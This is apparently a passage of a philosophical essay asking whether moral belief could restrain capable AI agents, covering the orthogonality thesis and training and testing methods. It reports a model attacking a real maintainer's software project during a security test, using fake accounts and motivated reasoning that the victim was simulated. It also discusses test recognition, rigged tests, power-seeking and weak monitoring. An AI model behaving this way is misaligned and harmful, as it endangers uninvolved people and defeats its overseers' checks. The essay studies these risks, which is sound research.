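This result is partly built into the test. If we specify everything that would make an agent stop, we have already specified much of its behaviour, so knowing whether it has a desire adds little to our predictions. In practice, nobody knows everything that would make an agent stop, so it can help to know whether it is acting on a belief or a desire. Suppose the agent learns that the manager who assigned the task had no authority to do so. It will probably stop if it was acting on a belief that it ought to obey the clinic, but if it just wants the service to run, it has no new reason to stop.

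The agent with only routines can't take the test, because it doesn't search for new means to a fixed end. If we changed it so that it did, then on Stalnaker's account it would already want the service to run. Smithies and Weiss would disagree if the agent had no feelings, but it would still take the servers.

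## Could a more intelligent AI be moved by moral belief alone?

Suppose the clinic's agent is far more intelligent than any human, and training has left it wanting only to keep the booking service online. It also learns a lot about ethics and comes to believe that taking the research team's servers would be wrong. If that belief could motivate the agent, it might leave the servers alone, even though nobody trained it to care about other people's property. It would still have an instrumental reason to take them, as Bostrom's convergence argument implies, but it would also have a motive not to. Convergent instrumental goals would then be less dangerous, even in an AI that started out wanting only paperclips.

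*Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026) describes an unspoken assumption that a more capable AI will also be more moral. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about them. On this view, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow those truths whether or not its designers wanted it to.

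The argument has three steps:

1. A sufficiently intelligent AI will know what is right.
2. Knowing what is right will motivate it to act accordingly, whatever else it wants.
3. This motivation will prevail over its other motives.

Step 2 is false on Sinhababu's version of the Humean theory, because the belief that taking the servers is wrong would stop only an agent that was already averse to doing wrong. Smith's version is less of an obstacle, because it allows a rational person's beliefs to produce new desires.

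The argument conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Tarsney counts this thesis among the further premises in the argument from convergent power-seeking to catastrophe. Without the thesis, someone might expect any AI clever enough to gain great power to be good enough to use that power well.

The Humean theory supports the thesis because, if beliefs can't motivate by themselves, greater intelligence can't give an AI particular motives just by leading it to particular beliefs. But Bostrom says the thesis doesn't depend on that theory, and he gives three ways it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves.

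### If Hume was wrong

**A strong desire could override the belief.** An agent's moral beliefs might move it a little, and a standing desire might move it much more. McDowell would object that moral requirements silence other considerations instead of competing with them. But he says this about fully virtuous people, and an agent obsessed with keeping a service online might never see its situation as they would.

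The thesis is about possible agents, so it is enough that some desire could be this strong. Moral belief can still have a good deal of practical influence. An agent only slightly moved by the wrongness of taking the servers might take them to raise its chance of success from 60% to 95%, but not from 98% to 99%. How much protection this gives depends on how strongly training makes AI systems want things, which the thesis does not cover.

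**High intelligence might not bring moral belief.** There may be no moral facts to learn. Even if there are, intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense might not be enough to learn them. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. An AI could have the same skill and lack whatever it takes to grasp moral facts fully.

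This is harder to believe of AI systems that learn from human writing. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out, language models already consistently show a high degree of moral understanding. A more capable model is unlikely to know less about ordinary morality. Bostrom can reply that answering ethical questions correctly isn't the same as fully comprehending ethics. But if the only sign of full comprehension is that the agent acts on it, we can't use an AI's intelligence to predict whether it will fully comprehend ethics.

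**The mind might contain nothing like beliefs and desires.** A possible test case is AIXI, a theoretical agent. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* uses it to defend the thesis. AIXI can be given any reward signal, and no other agent is better at earning that reward, up to a fixed constant. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody could run it, but computable approximations exist.

AIXI, though, predicts what will happen and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Its predictions work like beliefs and its reward works like a desire, so it isn't alien in the way Bostrom's argument requires. It is a good model of a Humean agent, because what it learns can affect its actions only by changing how much reward it expects. The Sokoban network also developed something like means-end beliefs as it learned to plan, without anyone building them in. An extremely intelligent mind with no such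 states may be possible, but neither example gives us much reason to expect one.

Armstrong's better argument is that anyone who rejects the thesis must claim there is some goal that no highly capable agent in the real world could have. Suppose that goal is counting sand. A powerful being threatens to destroy humanity unless people design a very intelligent sand-counter, and promises never to switch it on, so there is no moral objection to designing it. People have a million years and enormous resources. Anyone who thinks an intelligent agent couldn't have this goal must say that humanity would fail.

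That is very hard to accept. Armstrong excludes a few goals, such as wanting to be less intelligent, or a goal so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what it was. With these exceptions, the thesis is very plausible as a claim about which agents could exist. But a company training a model on human writing isn't trying to build a sand-counter, and moral knowledge might restrain most of the systems people build even if it wouldn't restrain every possible one.

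### The professor who doesn't care

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* defends the orthogonality thesis by separating moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without being motivated to do what they recommend.

Dung mainly criticizes an argument from Häggström that combines two views in moral philosophy. Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths. Moral internalism, in the strong version Dung considers, is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If both views are right, a superintelligence that discovered the moral truths would be motivated to follow them.

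In a 2020 survey, about 65% of philosophers who specialise in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what moral learning will cause. A strong internalist can accept that a professor of ethics might give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow it. They can say that when the professor calls lying wrong, this isn't a sincere moral judgement, perhaps because the professor only means that other people call it wrong. Likewise, if a superintelligence agreed that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the internalist would conclude that it hadn't really judged killing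 to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting."

This defeats the attempt to establish by definition that an AI would be safe, but not the causal claim, made by anti-Humeans such as Nagel, that recognising a reason can produce a desire. If moral reasoning has this effect in people, it might have it in some AI systems too. Dung's point about definitions can't settle whether it does, so we would have to study the systems.

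Dung also offers some evidence from how engineers train AI. They can train a system to be very good at earning almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because this earned points. Dung infers that an AI's final goal is independent of its ability to reach it. This assumes that the reward determines the goal, but the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin shows that the reward may not. That agent was still good at getting past obstacles while it pursued the wrong thing, which separately supports the independence of skill and goals. Dung leaves open whether training on any reward could also produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence.

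*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that knowledge and values couldn't be fully independent in living things, because they evolved together to serve survival and growth. What an organism learns depends on what it needs. Even if this is also true of AI, it offers little reassurance, because the convergence argument is about the danger of a drive to survive and grow.

### Could an AI reason its way to a better goal?

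Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the usual argument that AI could cause a catastrophe relies on two meanings of "intelligence". When people imagine an AI that escapes human control, they imagine something with more of the general intelligence that humans have. But humans can reflect on their goals, so someone brought up to count sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. Müller and Cannon argue that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching goals that somebody has already set.

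Dung answers that an AI could be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it. An AI that wants only paperclips will expect to get fewer of them if it starts wanting something else. This is right if an agent can be moved only by what serves its existing goals, but that assumption is very close to what Humeans and anti-Humeans disagree about. An anti-Humean could say that seeing that paperclips are pointless is enough to motivate the AI to change its goal.

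Müller and Cannon also doubt that a purely instrumental intelligence could become dangerous. They ask how a chess program, which has information only about its board, would begin to consider the rest of the world. This is less puzzling given recent agents such as Mythos 5, which went well beyond its assigned target to look for a flag without needing to evaluate whether the flag was worth having.

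The best published argument against the thesis is probably one that Petersen (2016) offers as a devil's advocate in *Superintelligence as superethical*, because it explains how reasoning could change a final goal. It starts from the premise that most goals are vague. If an AI is to make as many paperclips as possible, it is unclear whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper, or clips made after the AI has turned all the paper into clips. Nobody could program every answer in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its final goal is.

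Hume's view seems to rule out an AI being moved by moral belief alone. If the AI changes its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason must have been its real final goal. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary, and the AI hasn't learned anything. Petersen suggests that the AI could instead aim for coherence among its beliefs and possible goals. Coherence is enough of a standard to guide reasoning but, in Petersen's view, too formal to be a goal itself.

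Coherence also has to hold over time. Petersen discusses Sharon Street's version of Parfit's example, in which a woman called Hortense doesn't mind future pain if it will happen on a Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there. A coherent agent would instead plan in cooperation with its future selves.

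People can copy and alter software, so there may be no sharp line between an AI's future self and its descendant. Petersen thinks an AI that saw this would treat its descendants' goals as continuous with its own. It would also consider the goals of the people who made it, and try to make the kind of paperclips they had a use for. Those people's goals are connected with other people's, so the AI would end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals. Petersen thinks ethical reasoning is plausibly just this search for coherence.

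The early steps are convincing. A sensible agent has to interpret a vague goal, and asking what its designers wanted is a good way to do that. But an agent could settle whether staples count as paperclips by flipping a coin. It could also understand perfectly why its designers wanted paperclips without caring. People know that natural selection shaped them to have descendants, and many use contraception without feeling incoherent. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Petersen needs the connection between an AI and its designers to rule out an AI like that, but the connection doesn't seem strong enough.

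Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and admits that the argument may not work for an AI whose goal is simple enough to program exactly. Even 30% looks high if it rests on this argument alone. Still, Petersen's account fits language models better than it fits AIXI, because language models interpret requests by considering what people usually mean.

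### When a model says an attack would do harm

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, separate from those in Anthropic's own tests, allows a more direct look at whether a model's judgements affect what it does. In July 2026, during a capture-the-flag test with internet access deliberately switched on, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

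Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run in a simulation. They gave the model a summary of its work so far and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either asked it about the situation or let it carry on. When asked with about four pieces added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it was left to carry on, it kept attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 runs with all 16 pieces added.

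Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued in situations where, when asked, they said that continuing would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

A Humean would say that Mythos 5 judged that the attack would do harm, but wanted to finish the task and had little or no aversion to harming strangers. If this is right, the model is like Dung's professor, and more moral knowledge wouldn't help. An anti-Humean could object that "this would harm a real person" is a factual belief, and that the model may never have gone on to judge that it ought not to attack.

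The model may also have lacked the relevant judgement while it was acting. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm, and that reasoning often came with a claim that the target was simulated. In another experiment, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each turn of the runs with all 16 additions. As the runs went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated, though the evidence didn't support this.

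The model's reasons were often bad. For instance, it took the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many real programmers use them. It sometimes argued that a proper exercise would never require attacking an uninvolved stranger, so this stranger must be part of the exercise. It was using a sound moral principle to conclude that it could carry on. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", probably driven by a motive to complete the task.

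A strong motive can distort how an agent applies its general moral knowledge to a particular case, so even an intelligent AI may not know what is right in that case. Greater ability may not prevent this, since Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons more often than less capable Claude models did.

Finally, the model's answer may not have been a moral judgement. Training could have taught it to say the right thing about harm when someone asks, without much connection to how it acts in a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its alignment training carried over less well to such tasks. But the answers changed as the researchers added information, so they reflected something like a belief about the facts, even if we doubt that they expressed a moral judgement.

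Of these explanations, the absence of a clear judgement during the attack fits most of the evidence, though a model's written reasoning may leave out things that affect what it does. When the researchers added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Giving it 16 pieces of information about the victim had not had this effect. A Humean could say that the model wanted to follow instructions more than it wanted to avoid harm, while an anti-Humean could say that the prohibition finally made it judge that it ought to stop.

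Newer Claude models do much better. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
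| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |

More capable models weren't consistently more restrained. The rate rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and again across the three OpenAI models, though GPT-6 Astra usually said that the results it was seeing were fabricated, which makes its behaviour hard to interpret. The later Claude models refrained and cited harm, like the moral agents that *Against Coercion* hopes for. But they also suspected that someone was testing their alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement is real. Even if all of it is, it could come from training,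 since Anthropic trains its models to avoid harm. To support the hope that moral belief could move an AI whatever its training, a model would have to refrain from something that its training had given it every motive to do.

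## What would each answer change in how AI agents are trained and tested?

If developers can't count on moral belief to restrain an AI regardless of how it was trained, they have to train it to restrain itself and then test whether it does. Suppose the clinic's agent is still in development, and its developers want it to leave other teams' servers alone. They don't know whether it will act on a desire, a judgement, an intention or a set of learned routines, and each calls for somewhat different training and tests.

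### Training and tests for each kind of motive

If the agent has desires, training should aim at what it wants and how much. On Sinhababu's version of the Humean theory, explaining why the research team's claim matters will do nothing unless the agent already cares about something in the explanation. The developers would have to give it an aversion to using other people's servers, or a narrower desire for the service to run on the clinic's own. Tests should measure how large a gain outweighs the aversion. The developers could raise the agent's gain from the extra servers from 5 percentage points to 35 and then to 90, and see when it takes them. They should also block the obvious route and see whether the agent looks for another.

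If the agent acts on judgements, training should improve how it reaches them. Developers would have to reward the agent for weighing evidence fairly in the middle of a task, when the evidence is inconvenient, since that is where Mythos 5's reasoning went wrong. A test should give the agent good and bad reasons and check whether only the good ones change its behaviour. For example, the agent should become more careful when it learns that the research team needs its servers tonight, but it shouldn't become less careful when it hears a bad argument that nobody owns idle machines.

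An agent that acts on an intention also has to be able to drop it. Training on impossible tasks like Anthropic's could teach this, and testers could give the agent permission to stop halfway through a task.

Learned routines are the hardest to extend to new cases, because the agent has no underlying reason to apply a routine in an unfamiliar situation. Training should therefore cover as many kinds of situation as possible. Tests should count failures over a large and varied sample, including changes that shouldn't affect the agent's behavior, such as moving a reminder. If the agent takes the servers in one run out of 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

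Developers can also search records of past runs. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for incidents like Mythos 5's and missed the Opus 4.6 case. It later scanned roughly 481 million and found nothing else as serious. But these searches cover only situations that have already come up.

One agent may have several kinds of motive, so a sensible developer would run all these tests. The tests differ in how well their results apply to new cases. Developers who know how strong an aversion is can estimate what would overcome it in a case they never tried. If they know only that the agent behaved well 30,000 times, they have to hope that the next case resembles the earlier ones.

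### Motives that are strange but safe

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will give AIs a tangle of strange, inhuman drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training but would be catastrophic in a much more powerful AI. Joseph Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that the drives will be strange, but replies that they could still be safe.

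He accepts that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term values as hard as it can would leave a world roughly worthless by human standards. But developers need an AI that follows instructions without going "rogue" (by which he means things like resisting shutdown or seizing power), not one they would trust to run the universe. The motives that matter most are then the ones that lead it to reject rogue options.

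These motives are about actions rather than results. A person who refuses to lie on principle won't tell a lie now even to avoid telling five later. Likewise, Carlsmith's ideal AI would judge an action by whether it follows its instructions. It would let an engineer switch it off, even though it would then follow no more instructions. If a user told it to make money over ten years, it would pursue the money because that is what following the instruction consists in, not because the money was a final goal or a means to some later result. Carlsmith's argument works whether we say, with anti-Humeans, that this AI acts on a judgement about what it has been told to do or, with Humeans, that it acts on a desire to obey.

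To explain why the motive needn't be quite human, Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty" instead of honesty. Schmonesty leads to honest behaviour throughout training but to different behaviour in some odd cases. The danger depends on whether those cases include situations the AI will actually meet in which it could do great harm. Two honest people may also disagree about what honesty requires in far-fetched examples, and we can still trust both of them to keep a company's accounts.

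He compares this to image recognition. Someone can design a picture that a program mislabels as a cat when no human would, but the program still labels ordinary photographs of cats correctly, including ones unlike those it was trained on. Recognising a cat takes a less exact concept than producing the most cat-like image possible. He thinks rejecting rogue options is more like recognising a cat, whereas reshaping the world to fit a set of values is more like producing the most cat-like image.

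Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if an AI has many strange drives, at least one is likely to be open-ended, and then the AI can always get a little more of what it wants by gaining more power. Carlsmith answers that this gives the AI some reason to seize power but may not give it enough. Its choice also depends on how content it is with its other options, how averse it is to the methods it would have to use, and how much it fears the results of failing. A small open-ended desire is decisive only if seizing power has almost no downside for the AI. That may be true for a vastly superhuman AI, but it is much less likely to be true for the AIs of intermediate ability that Carlsmith wants to use for safety research.

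Carlsmith's main worry is that people will want AIs to pursue long-term results, and that such an AI will find ways around its other commitments. If it won't lie, it may find a route to power that involves no lying. The clinic's agent might refuse to touch the research team's servers but rent new ones on the clinic's credit card. Carlsmith points out that even scruples exactly like a human's wouldn't solve this if enough routes were open. Making the scruples stronger has a drawback too, because an agent with an absolute ban on risking harm may be too cautious to be useful.

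The other difficulty is that nobody can safely test whether an AI would seize power by giving it a real chance to, so developers have to infer what it would do from safer tests. They can stage a fake opportunity, but a capable model may recognise the fake, and training it on the cases where it misbehaved may only teach it to recognise fakes better. Strange motives make the inference harder because people are worse at predicting what such motives will lead an AI to do in a new situation. Carlsmith concedes this, and says that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power "seems extremely dangerous".

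His reply refutes the claim that an AI's motives must be exactly right, but leaves open how reliably good behaviour in training carries over to long tasks, where Mythos 5 did badly. Carlsmith observed that when models misbehaved, they mostly did so for recognisable ends such as finishing the task, though Mythos 5 fits that description and was still unsafe.

### Goals written in plain language

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who argued that Isabella in Smallville has beliefs and desires, also think that agents built like her are safer than systems that learn a goal from reward. They made this case when GPT-4 was among the best models. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A designer can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and its language model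 can distinguish stacking from flipping. The designer can also tell it that keys matter only for opening chests, which the agent that hoarded keys had no way of learning. Anyone can also read a language agent's goals and plans in its files.

They put numbers on the benefit, starting from estimates that Carlsmith published in 2021. Given that AI with general human-level abilities exists, he put the probability at 0.4 that it is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power. Given that, he put it at 0.65 that some of them meet situations in which they do seek it, then at 0.4 that this ends with humanity permanently losing control, and at 0.95 that losing control is an existential catastrophe. The product is

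0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate their view by dividing the first and third numbers by ten and halving the second:

0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005.

More modest reductions give about 1.9%. Either way, much of the improvement depends on assuming that the goal in the file is the one that motivates the agent.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it unlikely that the underlying model secretly serves goals of its own while planning Isabella's party. Nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to give misleading ones. Its parameters don't change while the agent runs, so it could carry out a long plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

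That answer suited Smallville better than it suits the agents of 2026. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the model correctly identified that it was taking actions, even if it was wrong about where. Readable notes are still an advantage, though a note such as "check the research team's servers on Friday" would look harmless.

A model can also depart from its written goal without having a secret plan. In the same UK AISI scenarios, some models often tried to attack outsiders and others never did. The written tasks can't explain that difference, so it must come from something in the models, whether we call it a desire or a disposition. Developers had trained them by reinforcement learning, so the old problem of rewarding the wrong thing can still affect how a model pursues the goal it reads in a file.

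Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss motivated reasoning, which other researchers had produced in older models by putting a biased hint in the prompt. They weren't very worried, because language agents wouldn't get biased prompts and GPT-4 didn't seem to have the problem. But Mythos 5 reasoned towards the convenient conclusion without a biased hint. Writing a goal in plain language solves the problem of telling an agent what we want, but it doesn't ensure that the agent wants it or that it wants nothing else.

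Their suggestion to have a weaker model check each plan before the agent carries it out is more convincing, because the checker can reject a plan to use the research team's servers without knowing why the agent proposed it.

### Giving an AI what it wants

Some unwanted motives might be easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a proposal from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, compares them to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but hunger doesn't stop them from being good people when they have food. Similarly, if an AI wants a high score from its grader, developers could give it one regardless of how good its work was, as long as they didn't catch it undermining them.

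The proposed method uses lotteries, like the ones that fixed the utility of Ana's coffee. Developers look for a cheap outcome S that the AI likes exactly as much as a 99% chance of the best cheap thing on offer, with a 1% chance of some neutral outcome. If the neutral outcome counts as 0 and the best one as 1, then S is worth 0.99. The developers then provide S after each task, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. An AI with only cheap preferences should try to seize control only if, by its own estimates,

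P(success) > 0.99 × P(the developers keep their word).

If the agent is 90% sure they will pay, it needs a chance of success above 89%. If ordinary work were worth only 0.3 to it, a chance above 30% would be enough.

The AI would also have less reason to hide what it wants. Redwood Research hopes an AI that no longer has to chase its score would put more effort into work people can't easily check, such as safety research.

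Satisfying some of an AI's motivations may leave a worse one in control. Suppose 90% of what drives an AI is easy to satisfy and 10% is a wish for power. Once the developers have satisfied the easy part, the wish for power may direct nearly everything the AI does, although it would still lose what they gave it if they caught it. An AI might also become lazy, disbelieve the offer, or be so capable that it expects to win anyway. Redwood Research therefore presents the idea as a measure for AIs that mostly want to help and can't yet overpower anyone.

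All of this assumes that the AI has something like a preference. If a coding agent rigs its tests because it wants the score, guaranteeing the score removes its reason to rig them. But if rigging tests is only a routine that training strengthened, the agent will keep doing it even when the score is guaranteed. Redwood Research expects some of this behaviour to be "hardwired" in that way. Guaranteeing the score would also fail to stop an agent that rigged the tests because it judged that the developers wanted them to pass.

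An AI has the relevant kind of preference if it acts to get an outcome and tries less once it has it. The preference doesn't have to be felt or meet Butlin's conditions for a desire. So the proposal can also serve as a test. If the rigging falls sharply when the score is guaranteed and returns when it isn't, that is good evidence that the agent was acting to get the score. One of Redwood Research's other reasons, that people may owe something to the AIs, probably requires more than such a preference.

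The first attempt to find such preferences had little success. When the proposal's author offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most, it reluctantly took the donation in one trial and declined to choose in the other. It mostly denied having such preferences. A summary of its reasoning included the remark that it wasn't a reward-seeker that "secretly wants a number to go up", so it may have thought that admitting to one would count against it.

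### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. Part of the argument was that the models were "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned across many contexts without Anthropic knowing. The report gave four grounds for this: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad motives, how the current models were trained, and tests of their alignment. Each ground alone supported only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger verdict depends on combining them. Combining them adds less confidence if one flaw could affect several of them. One such flaw would be that a model behaves well because it recognises tests, which the report lists among its limitations.

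In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

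We can be sure that a toddler won't rob a bank, whatever its character, because it isn't able to. METR agreed with Anthropic partly for this kind of reason. In the terms of METR's earlier report, that reassurance came from a lack of means, not a lack of motive.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the same gap across the industry, which has no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AIs might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. This gives researchers more time to study a model's motives before it becomes more capable. They don't yet know enough about any leading model's motives to rely on them if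 the model became capable of undermining human control.
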